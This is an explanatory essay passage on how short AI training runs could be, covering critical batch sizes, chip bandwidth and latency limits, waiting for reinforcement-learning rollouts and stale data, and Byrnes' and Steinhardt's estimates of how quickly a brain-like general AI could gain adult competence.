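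Zhang and colleagues also defined the critical batch size more strictly, as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more updates than it would if updates fell in exact proportion as the batch grew. On the curve from McCandlish and colleagues, that is about a fifth of the older critical batch size. In the worked example, a developer who stopped there would use 200 chips and train for 69 days, six times the minimum. That is sensible for a developer on a budget, but it is a poor guide to how fast a run could be.

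*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) applies Zhang and colleagues' rule that the critical batch size grows as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47, which is nearly a square root. The researchers set their batch sizes 20% below the resulting limit and then rounded down. If the rule holds for larger runs, ten times as much text allows batches about three times as large, so the number of sequential updates rises only about 3.4 times.

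Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, questioned the noise scale as a measure. The noise scale rests on simplifying assumptions, including that training uses the plainest form of gradient descent, whereas language models are normally trained with a more elaborate method called Adam. They instead tested batch sizes directly on two open language models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B. From a saved copy of a partly trained model, they trained several branches on another two billion tokens each, using different batch sizes and adjusting the learning rate to match. They looked for the largest batch whose final loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) was within 0.01 of the losses with smaller batches.

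The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens, for both models. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower than the critical batch size. An engineer who relied on it to choose a batch size would have used far smaller batches than necessary and might have concluded that training could not go any faster.

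Merrill and colleagues used this result to shorten a training run of OLMo 1B, starting with a small batch and doubling it twice as the critical batch size grew. The new run needed 43% fewer updates than the original and reached a slightly better final loss. The figure of 17 million tokens is not a firm upper limit, because they set the 0.01 margin arbitrarily and even larger batches might have worked in branches that ran for longer.

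We don't know whether the critical batch size keeps growing in the largest runs. Merrill and colleagues saw it level off within a run, and were unsure whether this fits the near-square-root growth that Zhang and colleagues found between runs. This affects the length of a run because ten times as much text requires ten times as many updates if batches stop growing, but only 3.4 times as many if they grow as Zhang and colleagues found.

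### The time it takes to exchange data

In the worked example, each update took ten seconds. A developer could shorten that by spreading the same batch over more chips, but the chips have to exchange data before an update can finish, and the time this takes doesn't fall as fast as the time spent on arithmetic.

Large runs also use methods other than data parallelism. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculation within each layer of the network. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers, and the examples pass from chip to chip. The later chips are idle until the first results reach them, so engineers split the batch into many small pieces and send them through in sequence. With eight stages and eight pieces, a simple pipeline leaves the chips idle 47% of the time. With 64 pieces, the idle time falls to 10%, but each piece is an eighth of the size. A better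 schedule can eliminate the idle time, but it also requires splitting the batch into many pieces.

Splitting the work of training into small pieces is a problem because chips calculate much faster than they can fetch data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that an H100, NVIDIA's leading chip when they wrote, can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. We can picture one chip's share of the work as a cube whose volume is the arithmetic and whose surface is the data that has to move. Halving every side cuts the volume to an eighth but the surface only to a quarter, so each unit of arithmetic needs twice as much data. If the pieces keep shrinking, the chip eventually spends most of its time waiting for data.

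Extra chips still speed up training despite this shortage of bandwidth (the amount of data a connection can carry per second), but they help less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that once bandwidth is the bottleneck, each chip's efficiency typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times as many chips would then make the run about five times as fast.

Latency, the delay before even the smallest result is ready or the smallest message arrives, is harder to get around. On the A100, an older NVIDIA chip, even the smallest matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds with standard software. Messages between chips add a few microseconds. Once these delays take up the whole update, adding chips doesn't make it faster.

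### From microseconds to months

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used these delays to estimate the largest model anyone could train in three months. The calculation below uses their typical values.

1. The model has 100 blocks of layers. An update goes through them forwards and then backwards, with two matrix multiplications per block each way, which makes 400 in sequence.
2. Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, so an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
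3. Three months has room for about 2.2 billion such updates.
4. If each batch contains four million tokens, the model can train on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
5. A common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of compute is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. By this rule, the model would have about 440 trillion parameters.
6. At six operations per parameter per token, the run uses about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

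By one estimate, the largest training run that could be completed in three months is roughly 10³¹ FLOP, though this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Under the estimate's assumptions, no number of chips could complete a larger run in that time.

Efficiency would fall long before that. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also built a simulation that tries every way of dividing the work and picks the fastest. They counted a run as efficient if its chips achieved at least 80% of what a chip can sustain on its own. For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, a three-month run on H100s stayed efficient up to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly sixty times the training compute of Grok 3.

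The result for the older A100 was slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The H100 does arithmetic about three times as fast, but its connections between servers are only twice as fast, so the network limits it sooner. Faster arithmetic still shortens runs that are small enough, but it doesn't raise this limit unless the network improves too.

The next table gives the efficient limit for dense three-month runs with other hardware or other batch sizes.

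| Assumption | Efficient up to |
|---|---|
| H100s as normally connected | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| All chips connected as fast as those within one server | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both of these improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Normal H100s, but batches grow much faster with compute | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

Better hardware helps most when bandwidth and latency improve together. Systems already on sale in 2024 provided some of this improvement by extending NVIDIA's fastest connections across many servers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that these systems would allow efficient runs of about 10³⁰ FLOP. They thought anything like present technology could probably cut delays tenfold at most, because sending a result to another chip would then take only a few times as long as a chip takes to read its own memory.

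The last row of the table depends on how quickly the critical batch size grows, so the disagreement over batch sizes matters a lot here. For their main estimate, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run with a thousand times as much compute can use batches about three times as large. They derived this from the theory behind the noise scale, the measure that Merrill and colleagues later found unreliable. For the last row they used a rule from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which they called rather optimistic, in which the same increase in compute allows batches ten times as large. The growth that Zhang and colleagues measured falls in between, at about five times, if text and model size grow together.

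The assumed starting point may also be too low. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph typically used batches of four million tokens, about a quarter of the size at which the OLMo models levelled off. In their simpler formula, the efficient limit grows with the square of the batch size, so batches of 17 million tokens would make it about sixteen times higher, or roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Tests on models of one and seven billion parameters can't show what would work for a model a thousand times larger, but there is no strong reason to treat 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP as a hard limit.

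The model is also too favourable in some ways, because it leaves out chip failures, which would be common in a cluster of a million chips, and some of the data movement in real networks. Money is likely to be an obstacle too. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars.

### How short could the largest known runs have been?

The limits above are for three-month runs, but the same formulas can also estimate the shortest time for a run of a given size. If the batch size and number of layers are fixed, the compute of the largest possible run grows with the square of its duration. The shortest duration therefore grows with the square root of the compute, so a run with a hundredth of the compute can finish in a tenth of the time.

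Applying this to three of the largest language models on record gives the following rough estimates for training on H100s.

| Model | Actual duration | Shortest efficient run | Latency limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95 days | 3 days | 2 hours |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 89 days | 4 days | 3 hours |
| Grok 3 | 90 days | 12 days | 9 hours |

A hundredfold error in the compute limits would make these times wrong by a factor of ten. The times assume 20 tokens per parameter, but Llama 3.1 used about 40, which means more updates and a somewhat longer minimum training time. The times cover only arithmetic and communication, so training that has to wait for rollouts could take longer.

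Even with these uncertainties, the estimates suggest that the three-month runs of 2023 to 2025 were probably well above the minimum length. To train Grok 3 in 12 days instead of 90, xAI would have needed seven or eight times as many H100s, which would have run almost as efficiently. The nine-hour limit is impractical because that much arithmetic would require more than ten million H100s running at full speed. The real number would be far higher, since the chips would be idle most of the time at the latency limit.

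The minimum training time would matter more if runs kept growing on the same technology. A run with a hundred times the compute of Grok 3 would need about four months to train efficiently on normally connected H100s. Buying more H100s would shorten the run, but each additional day saved would cost more than the last.

Developers can lower the minimum training time on parallel hardware by changing the training method. Larger batches reduce the number of updates, as Merrill and colleagues showed when they increased the batch size during training. Neural networks with fewer but wider layers need fewer sequential steps per update, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on how much this would reduce performance. They also mention second-order methods, which use information about how the gradient changes and might allow far larger batches. Researchers have worked on these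 methods for years without making them practical for the largest models. Faster connections between chips also lower the minimum by shortening each update. The minimum therefore depends on both the algorithm and the connections between chips, and an AI system that was good at AI research would presumably work on both.

A laboratory may be able to shorten its runs without more chips. Suppose it trains four models side by side, each on a quarter of its chips, and each takes 90 days. If it instead trained one model at a time on all its chips, each run would take about 23 days, provided the chips worked as efficiently in the larger group. It would still finish four models in 90 days, but each model after the first could benefit from the results of earlier runs.

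## When does learning have to wait for experience?

The text for pretraining exists before the run begins, so no update has to wait for it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own data by attempting tasks, and often nobody can tell how well an attempt, or rollout, went until it ends. An update that needs finished rollouts has to wait for them, even if the developer has unlimited chips. If a run needs S updates in sequence, and each waits for new rollouts that take time L, the run lasts at least S × L.

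Suppose a model practises on tasks that take eight hours each and needs 1,000 updates. The run then takes at least 8,000 hours, or 333 days. A million extra chips could run a million extra attempts at once, and the larger batches might reduce the number of updates needed, but only up to about the critical batch size. If the model worked ten times as fast, the minimum would fall to 33 days.

A thousand updates is a realistic number. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model for 6,000 updates and a larger one for 1,450.

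A training game of Dota 2 could take up to two hours, but Berner and colleagues sent out new parameters for OpenAI Five about once a minute. If they had waited for whole games played with the latest parameters, they could have made only one update every two hours, and the 180 days of training would have taken nearly 60 years.

### Why more chips don't speed up a rollout

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates how fast a model can write this way. A typical large model has about 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that must run in sequence. A multiplication big enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds, so 200 of them take 20 milliseconds, which allows 50 tokens a second. During the same 20 milliseconds, the chips can also work on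 the next token of many other rollouts. Extra chips therefore allow more rollouts at once but don't make each one proportionally faster.

Memory also slows rollouts, because reading the model's parameters for each token takes longer than the arithmetic. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *DORA* that developers can't simply speed up the longest rollouts by adding computing power. Spreading the parameters over more chips helps somewhat but adds communication delays.

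The leading models of 2026 generate text at about the speed in that estimate. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* gives 54 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 52 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both at their highest effort settings. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* gives 104 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

Developers can generate rollouts much faster if they accept a smaller model or use special hardware. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a small coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. At 54 tokens a second, a model writes about 1.6 million tokens in eight hours. At 1,000 a second, the same output would take 26 minutes, and the 1,000 updates in the example would take 18 days instead of 333. That assumes the model spends all its time writing. If it spends half the time waiting for programs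 to run, faster writing can at most halve the length of the rollout.

### Waiting for the slowest attempt

An update normally needs a whole batch of rollouts, so it has to wait for the slowest one. Many developers now have a model attempt each task several times and train it on how the attempts compare, which requires the results of every attempt. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba used this method to train models to build whole software projects from written descriptions. One model, with 122 billion parameters, made 16 attempts at each task. An attempt took 1.93 hours on average, but the slowest of the 16 took an average of 2.96 hours.

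The gap can be much wider. In mathematics and coding, Hu and colleagues at Meituan, another Chinese company, found that the longest 1% of answers were more than ten times the median length. For models that use tools over many steps, *Heddle* (2026) reports that the slowest attempt took over four times as long as the median. Larger batches make this worse, because a batch with more attempts is more likely to include an extremely slow one. The added delay offsets part of the time a developer saves by using larger batches to reduce the number of updates.

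Generating rollouts takes up most of the time in many RL runs. In one *PEARL* (2026) experiment, a model with eight billion parameters learned to fix software bugs. Rollouts took up 81.8% of the running time, even though they had four times as many GPUs as the updates did.

### Games, computer tasks and the physical world

How long a rollout takes also depends on where the experience comes from. A computer can simulate a board game exactly because the rules fully define the game. A serious chess game between two people can last for hours, but each of the chips playing AlphaZero's training games finished one about every 3.7 seconds. Engineers also train robots in physics simulators, which can run faster than real time. These simulators only approximate friction, contact and wear, so a robot that has learned to walk in one may fall over on a real floor.

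A simulator that could run fast may run slowly in practice. OpenAI slowed down its Dota 2 games to fit more of them onto its computers, but a team with unlimited computers would have preferred faster games.

Computer tasks such as programming run at the speed of the software and of the model using it. Some are quick, but when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.8, Alibaba's flagship model with 2.4 trillion parameters, 61.1% of the tasks had at least one attempt that took four hours or more. A faster model or computer would shorten these attempts.

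More chips don't speed up a physical process. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine et al., 2016) reports more than 800,000 attempts at picking up objects, collected over two months with between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time, or roughly one attempt a minute for each arm. More arms would have collected the same number sooner, but each attempt would still have taken about a minute. If each update had to wait for one attempt, 1,000 updates in sequence would take less than a day. If each had to wait for a biology experiment in which cells grow for three days, 1,000 updates would take over eight years, however many laboratories took part.

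### Horizon length

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, partly by comparison with the human brain. One of its central quantities is horizon length, the average subjective time it takes to tell whether a change to a system helped or hurt. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, so its horizon is about a second. A system that learned to run a company purely from its yearly profits would have a horizon of at least a year.

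In Cotra's calculation, training compute is the product of three numbers:

**training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length in seconds × number of samples**

In an example with invented numbers, a model uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per subjective second and needs 10¹² samples. With a horizon of one second, training takes 10²⁷ FLOP. With a horizon of eight hours, or 28,800 seconds, it takes about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is more than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought anyone could complete in three months.

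A long horizon also lengthens each sequential step. More chips can handle the extra computation, since copies of the model can collect samples in parallel, but each sample still takes eight subjective hours, or 48 minutes for a model running at ten times human speed.

However, the estimate depends heavily on the horizon, which may be much shorter than the task. A typical game of Dota 2 lasts 45 minutes, but for much of its training OpenAI Five counted only rewards expected over roughly the next three minutes. It played better when Berner and colleagues later extended this to between six and twelve minutes. Language models also learn a great deal with a one-second horizon before they attempt a long task. Qwen 3.8 needed only 48 updates on software projects to raise its success rate on a test of such projects from 52.5% to 58.5%. It would presumably have needed far more if it hadn't already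 known how to program.

### Learning from slightly old rollouts

Developers can avoid some of the waiting with asynchronous RL, in which some chips keep generating rollouts while others update the model. By the time a rollout finishes, the model may be several versions ahead of the one that started it. Berner and colleagues call this gap staleness and measure it in model versions.

If training may use rollouts up to K versions old, K + 1 updates can take place in the time that one rollout takes, and the minimum duration falls to S × L ÷ (K + 1). For 1,000 updates on eight-hour tasks, the minimum is 8,000 ÷ (K + 1) hours.

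| Permitted staleness | Least duration | With a model ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 versions | 333 days | 33 days |
| 1 version | 167 days | 17 days |
| 4 versions | 67 days | 7 days |
| 8 versions | 37 days | 4 days |

The table's assumption that old rollouts are as useful as new ones is too optimistic. An old rollout shows what worked for an earlier version of the model, and the current version might act differently in the same situation. Training methods partly correct for this by weighting the data according to how likely the current model is to produce it, usually with a limit on the weights.

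Berner and colleagues measured the effect of stale data on learning by making the machines that played Dota 2 hold their data in a queue before sending it on. A delay of about eight model versions, only a few minutes in a project that lasted months, slowed learning significantly. These were small runs that covered only about the first week of training, so the effect might be different later. Early in the project, the machines had sent their data only after whole games. By then it could be thousands of updates old, and the updates based on it were often useless or harmful. The final system sent about 30 seconds of play at a time and aimed to keep the data between zero and one version old.

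Some overlap was still much better than none. In another small test, Berner and colleagues compared their usual asynchronous method with a run that used only fresh data. Both needed a similar number of updates, but the asynchronous run reached the same skill level nearly three times as fast in elapsed time.

Language models may tolerate staler data. Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA kept the training of a 30-billion-parameter model stable for 1,450 updates at a lag of eight versions. This is hard to compare with the Dota 2 result, because each new version of OpenAI Five included 32 updates, so a lag of eight versions meant about 256 updates. Training on stale data can also be stable but slower than training on fresh data.

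Reported speed-ups from recent asynchronous systems are similar to the one in Dota 2. According to *Relax* (2026), a 2025 system called AReaL made training up to 2.77 times as fast. Hu and colleagues at Meituan report training up to 2.12 times as fast as when it waits for every rollout, with equally good results. Alibaba's system moves chips between rollouts and updates as needed. It completed Qwen 3.8's 48 updates in 75 hours, compared with 91 hours when all the chips switched together and 135 hours when each chip had a fixed job. At one update every 94 minutes, 1,000 updates would take about 65 days.

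The comparisons at Alibaba used the same number of GPUs for each method, so they mainly measure how much idle time the new system removed. They don't show how much faster a developer with unlimited chips could train a model.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness that builds up during a rollout from the staleness that builds up while the finished rollout waits for training. Better scheduling can reduce the waiting, but an eight-hour rollout will be stale by the time it ends if anyone updates the model in the meantime.

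Developers can also switch to the new parameters in the middle of a rollout, as OpenAI did in Dota 2. Hu and colleagues at Meituan point out that with language models, the chips then have to reprocess everything in the rollout so far, and the finished rollout mixes the work of several versions of the model. Developers could instead abandon the slowest rollouts, but these often contain the long chains of reasoning that the model most needs to learn from. The Meituan system lets each rollout finish with the version that started it, while new rollouts use the latest one.

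### Rewarding partial progress

OpenAI Five could learn from fragments of a game because its rewards depended not just on who won but also on events during the game, such as collecting resources and characters dying. When Berner and colleagues removed these extra rewards in a small test, the system still learned to beat a simple hand-written program, but it needed much more experience.

The drawback of intermediate rewards is that someone has to decide what counts as progress, and the choice may be slightly wrong. While looking for a bug, one of the OpenAI researchers found that setting 128 of the model's learned numbers to zero made it win about 55% of its games against the unchanged version. The team thinks training had missed this improvement because the change hardly affected the intermediate rewards. A system trained this way gets better at collecting rewards, which usually but not always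 makes it better at winning.

At Alibaba, Wang and colleagues capped the length of each rollout with a time limit. They also gave partial credit for unfinished software, which let the model learn something from attempts that ran out of time. But the system discarded attempts that used up their whole time budget before it could score them. For Qwen 3.8, the time limit ended the longest attempt in 38.2% of tasks, so the model may have learned less from the hardest tasks than from the easier ones.

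### Practising on shorter tasks

A developer can also train a model on short tasks and hope the skill carries over to long ones. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, tried this at Meta with machine-learning engineering, part of the work of building better AI. In these tasks, a language model writes code that trains another model, runs it, looks at the result and tries again. Each run took nearly 200 seconds on average, and a single attempt could involve many runs, so RL was too slow to be practical.

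Most of that time went on processing large datasets. Zhou and colleagues therefore had language models invent small tasks modelled on real ones, each with 50 to 200 examples. A task about classifying photographs of animals, for example, could become one about rating damage to roads. This cut the average running time to under 15 seconds. The models also earned rewards for reaching a series of milestones.

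The skill carried over to full-size problems from data-science competitions, where models trained with RL on the small tasks won medals 20% to 67% more often than the same models trained to imitate good solutions. RL on the full-size tasks was impractical, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the models lost by practising on small ones. Some problems of working with large datasets, such as running out of memory, hardly arise with 200 examples.

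Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) relies on a different kind of transfer. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the same learning algorithm can master both games. AI systems might therefore use tasks inside a data centre to develop an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does, or fewer, and then apply it to jobs in the outside world. Forethought thinks companies could gather the data for this in a few months.

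That estimate depends on an algorithm that nobody has yet, and it is more plausible for jobs in which results come quickly. A better algorithm could learn more from each clinical trial, but if the trial follows its patients for two years, the outcome still takes two years.

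## How long would a general AI take to gain broad competence?

People take twenty or thirty years to grow from newborns into competent adults. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Steven Byrnes used a human upbringing to estimate that a general AI would need about 140 days to become competent if it learned the way a brain does.

### A human upbringing in FLOP

Byrnes started from a figure in Cotra's 2020 report on when AI could transform the economy. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, Cotra treated computing power as a key bottleneck, so her estimates are in FLOP rather than days. One of them, the lifetime anchor, starts from the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on the brain's computing power, had a median estimate of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives

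**10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP**

GPT-4 took about twenty times as much, and Grok 3 about 350 times.

Cotra didn't think 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough. She multiplied it by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because many current models need far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and partly because manufactured things tend to take much more energy to produce than their natural counterparts. She still gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% in her forecast. One reason was that many companies could have afforded much more than the roughly $10 million that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost in 2019, yet none had produced an AI that transformed the economy.

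Byrnes answered that companies can't run an algorithm nobody has discovered. He assumed that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm, that this algorithm is fundamentally different from today's neural networks, that people could understand it but haven't worked it out yet, and that they eventually will. He didn't fully believe these assumptions, and asked only what would follow from them.

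An AI with that algorithm would presumably need about as much experience as a person. Byrnes also thought that the factor of 1,000 counted the inefficiency of human engineering twice, because Carlsmith had already estimated how much computation chips would need to do the brain's work. He expected the right factor to be well below one after a few years of improvements, since simulating every neuron in a circuit is wasteful when engineers know what the circuit computes. For example, one line of code containing a sine function could produce the same rhythm as thirty neurons passing a wave of activity around a loop.

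### From FLOP to days

To convert FLOP to days, Byrnes used AlphaStar, which he says took 14 days and 10²³ FLOP to train. Ten times as much computation at the same rate takes 140 days. Fitting 30 years of experience into 140 days means going through about 80 seconds of it every second.

The two AlphaStar figures may not describe the same training run. The 14-day run produced the January 2019 version, but Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP is for the October version, which trained for 44 days. With 44 days, the same calculation gives about 400 days, or 27 seconds of experience per second of training. Both results depend on the brain-like algorithm being at least as easy to spread over many chips as AlphaStar's was.

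The chips might not be able to exchange data fast enough. In 2015, the research group AI Impacts compared brains with supercomputers by how many connections in a network each could follow per second. By this measure, the best supercomputers could not quite simulate a brain at normal speed, so simulating 30 years of experience would take more than 30 years.

Byrnes thought this comparison was too pessimistic because it assumes that connections run between random points, so that on a large machine nearly every signal has to travel from one chip to another. But most connections in a brain are short. If 400 chips divided an adult brain between them, each would simulate a cube about 13.5 millimetres across, and most signals would stay within one cube.

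| Signals | Number per second |
|---|---|
| All signals in the brain (AI Impacts) | 18 trillion to 640 trillion |
| Between chips, along long fibres | 0.3 billion to 6 billion |
| Between chips, along short fibres that cross a boundary | 8 billion to 160 billion |

The traffic between chips is therefore less than a thousandth of the total. Byrnes warned that these numbers were very rough, and a second way of counting gave about 17 times as many boundary crossings. Even with that higher count, the traffic between chips would be less than a hundredth of the total.

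His more general argument was that silicon chips are about ten million times as fast as neurons, and that the brain's algorithm must be easy to divide up because billions of slow neurons run it together. Even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing the work, the simulation would run at 100 times normal speed.

Byrnes thought it at least plausible, meaning a probability above about 25%, that waiting for training runs would delay transformative AI by less than five years. One or two full-length runs might be enough, alongside many smaller experiments, and engineers could probably salvage a run that went wrong. He expected the work of turning the first crude version of the algorithm into efficient software to cause a delay of perhaps three to six years.

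### Is 140 days a minimum?

The 140-day estimate assumes that the developer has only as much computing power as AlphaStar's developers used. A developer with 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ usable FLOP per second, would have a total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, close to the average rate at which xAI trained Grok 3. It would finish 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours.

With Cotra's factor of 1,000, the same chips take 290 days. Runs of that size are becoming feasible sooner than she expected. In a 2025 assessment described in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox found that she had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms).

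The seven-hour figure covers only the time for the arithmetic. To get 30 years of experience in seven hours, a single learner would have to run about 38,000 times as fast as a person. With 250 times as many chips, each cube is smaller and the total area of the boundaries is about six times larger. Adjusting Byrnes's count of signals for this speed and area, the chips would have to exchange between 2 × 10¹⁵ and 4 × 10¹⁶ signals a second, but the best supercomputer of 2021 could follow only about 10¹⁴ connections a second. An efficient version of the algorithm might need far fewer signals than a neuron-by-neuron simulation, but training one learner in seven hours looks out of reach on hardware of that kind.

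If learning could run at most 100 times as fast as life, 30 years of experience would take about 110 days on any number of chips. In general,

**duration ≥ sequential years ÷ greatest speed**

Sequential years are the subjective years that have to come one after another. The table shows how much the result depends on both numbers.

| Sequential years | 10 times human speed | 100 times | 1,000 times |
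|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 years | 110 days | 11 days |
| 15 | 18 months | 55 days | 5.5 days |
| 5 | 6 months | 18 days | 44 hours |
| 2 | 73 days | 7 days | 18 hours |

Language models give some idea of realistic speeds. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt took 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens, as the speed of human thought. By that standard, a model that writes 50 tokens a second, as the leading models of 2026 do, is about six times as fast as a person. A model that writes 1,000 tokens a second is about 120 times as fast, and would do 30 years of human thinking in three months.

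The human figure of 380 words a minute is doubtful. People seem to think in brief flashes of words, and the figure is the rate of those flashes. The same thoughts would come to about 4,200 words a minute if written out in full sentences, which would make both models look eleven times slower relative to people.

Steinhardt expected models in 2030 to run at about five times human speed, though he thought anything from half to twenty times was possible. Developers could make each copy 25 times faster, or about 125 times human speed, by spreading it over more chips and accepting a fifth of the total output from the same hardware.

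### Do the years have to come in order?

One reader replied to Byrnes that the speed of a single copy hardly matters. Like AlphaZero, a general AI could gather experience through many copies at once, and if it learned from games, books and videos together, it could probably use as many chips as its owners had. The reader cited Geiping and colleagues (2021), whose image-recognition network needed 3,000 sequential updates when each used the entire dataset, compared with 117,000 with small batches. With unlimited hardware, that could make training 39 times faster.

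In response, Byrnes imagined an AI with a mind like an eight-year-old's. Its owners make ten copies, and each spends an hour on a different activity, such as reading a book about trucks, watching a television programme about baking, or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. Byrnes asked whether the owners could then combine everything the copies learned into one model that would be as good as a single copy that had done all ten activities in turn.

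Today's neural networks can merge what many copies learn, and data parallelism already does this. Byrnes thought a biologist would say that learning can't be merged this way, because brains didn't evolve to merge. The reader objected that animals can't copy or merge themselves, whatever their learning algorithm would allow, so their example isn't evidence either way.

Byrnes thought that copies of an AI could save some time by studying unrelated subjects separately, especially if they merged often. But some knowledge presupposes other knowledge, as exponentiation does multiplication. He didn't know whether splitting up the work would reduce 30 sequential years to 15, to five or to two. He regarded the 140-day estimate as conservative in this respect because it assumes that copies don't pool what they learn.

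The order of subjects doesn't determine how long each one takes. If a child needs 200 hours of practice to master multiplication, 200 copies of an AI might practise for an hour each, merge, and go on to exponentiation together. To calculate a minimum training time from the order of subjects, we need to know the number of lessons in the longest chain where each depends on the one before, and how short each lesson can be.

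Suppose every lesson takes at least one subjective hour, however many copies of the AI share it. A chain of 1,000 lessons would take at least 42 days at human speed, or ten hours at 100 times human speed. A chain of 100,000 lessons would take over eleven years at human speed, or at least 42 days at 100 times human speed. Nobody has measured how long a chain broad competence requires.

A brain-like algorithm might also benefit less from pooling than today's networks. Another reader pointed out that the brain seems to learn quickly from one experience at a time, and nobody knows how. Since the critical batch size is a ratio of examples to updates, an algorithm that needed a thousandth of the examples but as many updates would have a critical batch size a thousandth as large. So the efficiency that lets a person learn from only 30 years of experience could make it harder to divide those years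 among copies.

### A million copies learning at once

Steinhardt supports pooling with an argument he credits to Geoffrey Hinton. Many copies of a model talk to users, and each computes how its parameters should change based on its conversations. A central server averages these changes and applies the result to every copy. A million copies running at human speed would gather a million days of experience each day, or about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounds to 2,500.

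He supports the figure of a million copies with two estimates.

1. He expected the developer of a leading model in 2030 to have used enough compute in training to run the model for 1.8 million years at human speed. If training took at most 1.2 years, the developer must have enough chips to run 1.5 million copies at once.
2. In January 2023, ChatGPT had about 13 million users a day. If each asked for a few minutes' worth of text, the model produced about 50,000 days' worth of text each day. A service with twenty times as much use would reach a million.

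The first estimate is a forecast, and its 1.8 million years could be anywhere from 400,000 to ten million. He also assumes pooling wastes little of the experience, because developers routinely use batches of millions of tokens.

But a million copies fill a batch very quickly. For the OLMo models, Merrill and colleagues found that batches worked well up to about 17 million tokens, or 17 tokens from each copy. To stay within that limit, copies running at human speed would have to pool what they had learned every two seconds, and it usually takes longer than that to find out whether a conversation went well. Steinhardt's estimate depends on using larger batches, which larger models or more varied experience may allow.

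Years of experience are also a poor measure of how much a model has learned. At 500 tokens a minute, a person would take about 61,000 years to read the 16 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1. Meta trained the model on them in 89 days, which is nearly 700 years of reading a day, so pretraining already pools experience on close to the scale Steinhardt describes. Llama 3.1 gained very broad knowledge this way, but clearly not what a person would gain from 61,000 years of study.

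A critic of the forecast made a similar point about chatbots that learn from their users. A person who studies for years looks for gaps in their knowledge, follows up difficult questions and connects subjects, whereas a chatbot answers whatever people ask. People mostly ask for things they expect it to do well, so more such conversations might teach it little about what it does badly.

### From training time to running speed

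Some people have used training time to estimate how fast a finished AI would think. One version, from an online debate about how quickly AI would overtake people, assumes a developer with a fixed budget. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, the developer should buy its chips about two years before its deadline (2.2 years by the formula in *The longest training run*). If the AI needs 20 subjective years of training and gets them in two calendar years, it must run at ten times human speed, and it would still think that fast when it started work.

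This holds only if the 20 years must be sequential. Ten copies running at human speed and pooling their learning could accumulate 20 years of experience in two years.

In the next step of the same argument, the developer trains 100 versions side by side and keeps the best. If that version then had all the hardware, it could run at 1,000 times human speed. But it would be easier to use the hardware to run 100 copies at ten times human speed each. Running one copy a hundred times faster would be possible only if the work of producing a single thought could be split across 100 times as many chips.

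Another participant objected that people don't spend all of their first 20 years learning, since they also sleep, watch television and waste time. Subtracting only eight hours of sleep a day leaves about 13 years, and the AI would need to run at just under seven times human speed to fit them into two years. If five years of concentrated learning were enough, two and a half times human speed would do. Byrnes had made a similar point about his own estimate, saying that the cleverest 15-year-olds program better than most adults. We don't know how much of a childhood an AI could skip, because some of what looks like wasted time may be useful.

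### Could it take only two weeks?

By 2025, Byrnes had come to expect much shorter training, with a brain-like AI going from a blank start to adult human level in perhaps a couple of weeks. He argued that developers facing a year-long run would do better to spend a few months making the algorithm faster and then train it in much less time.

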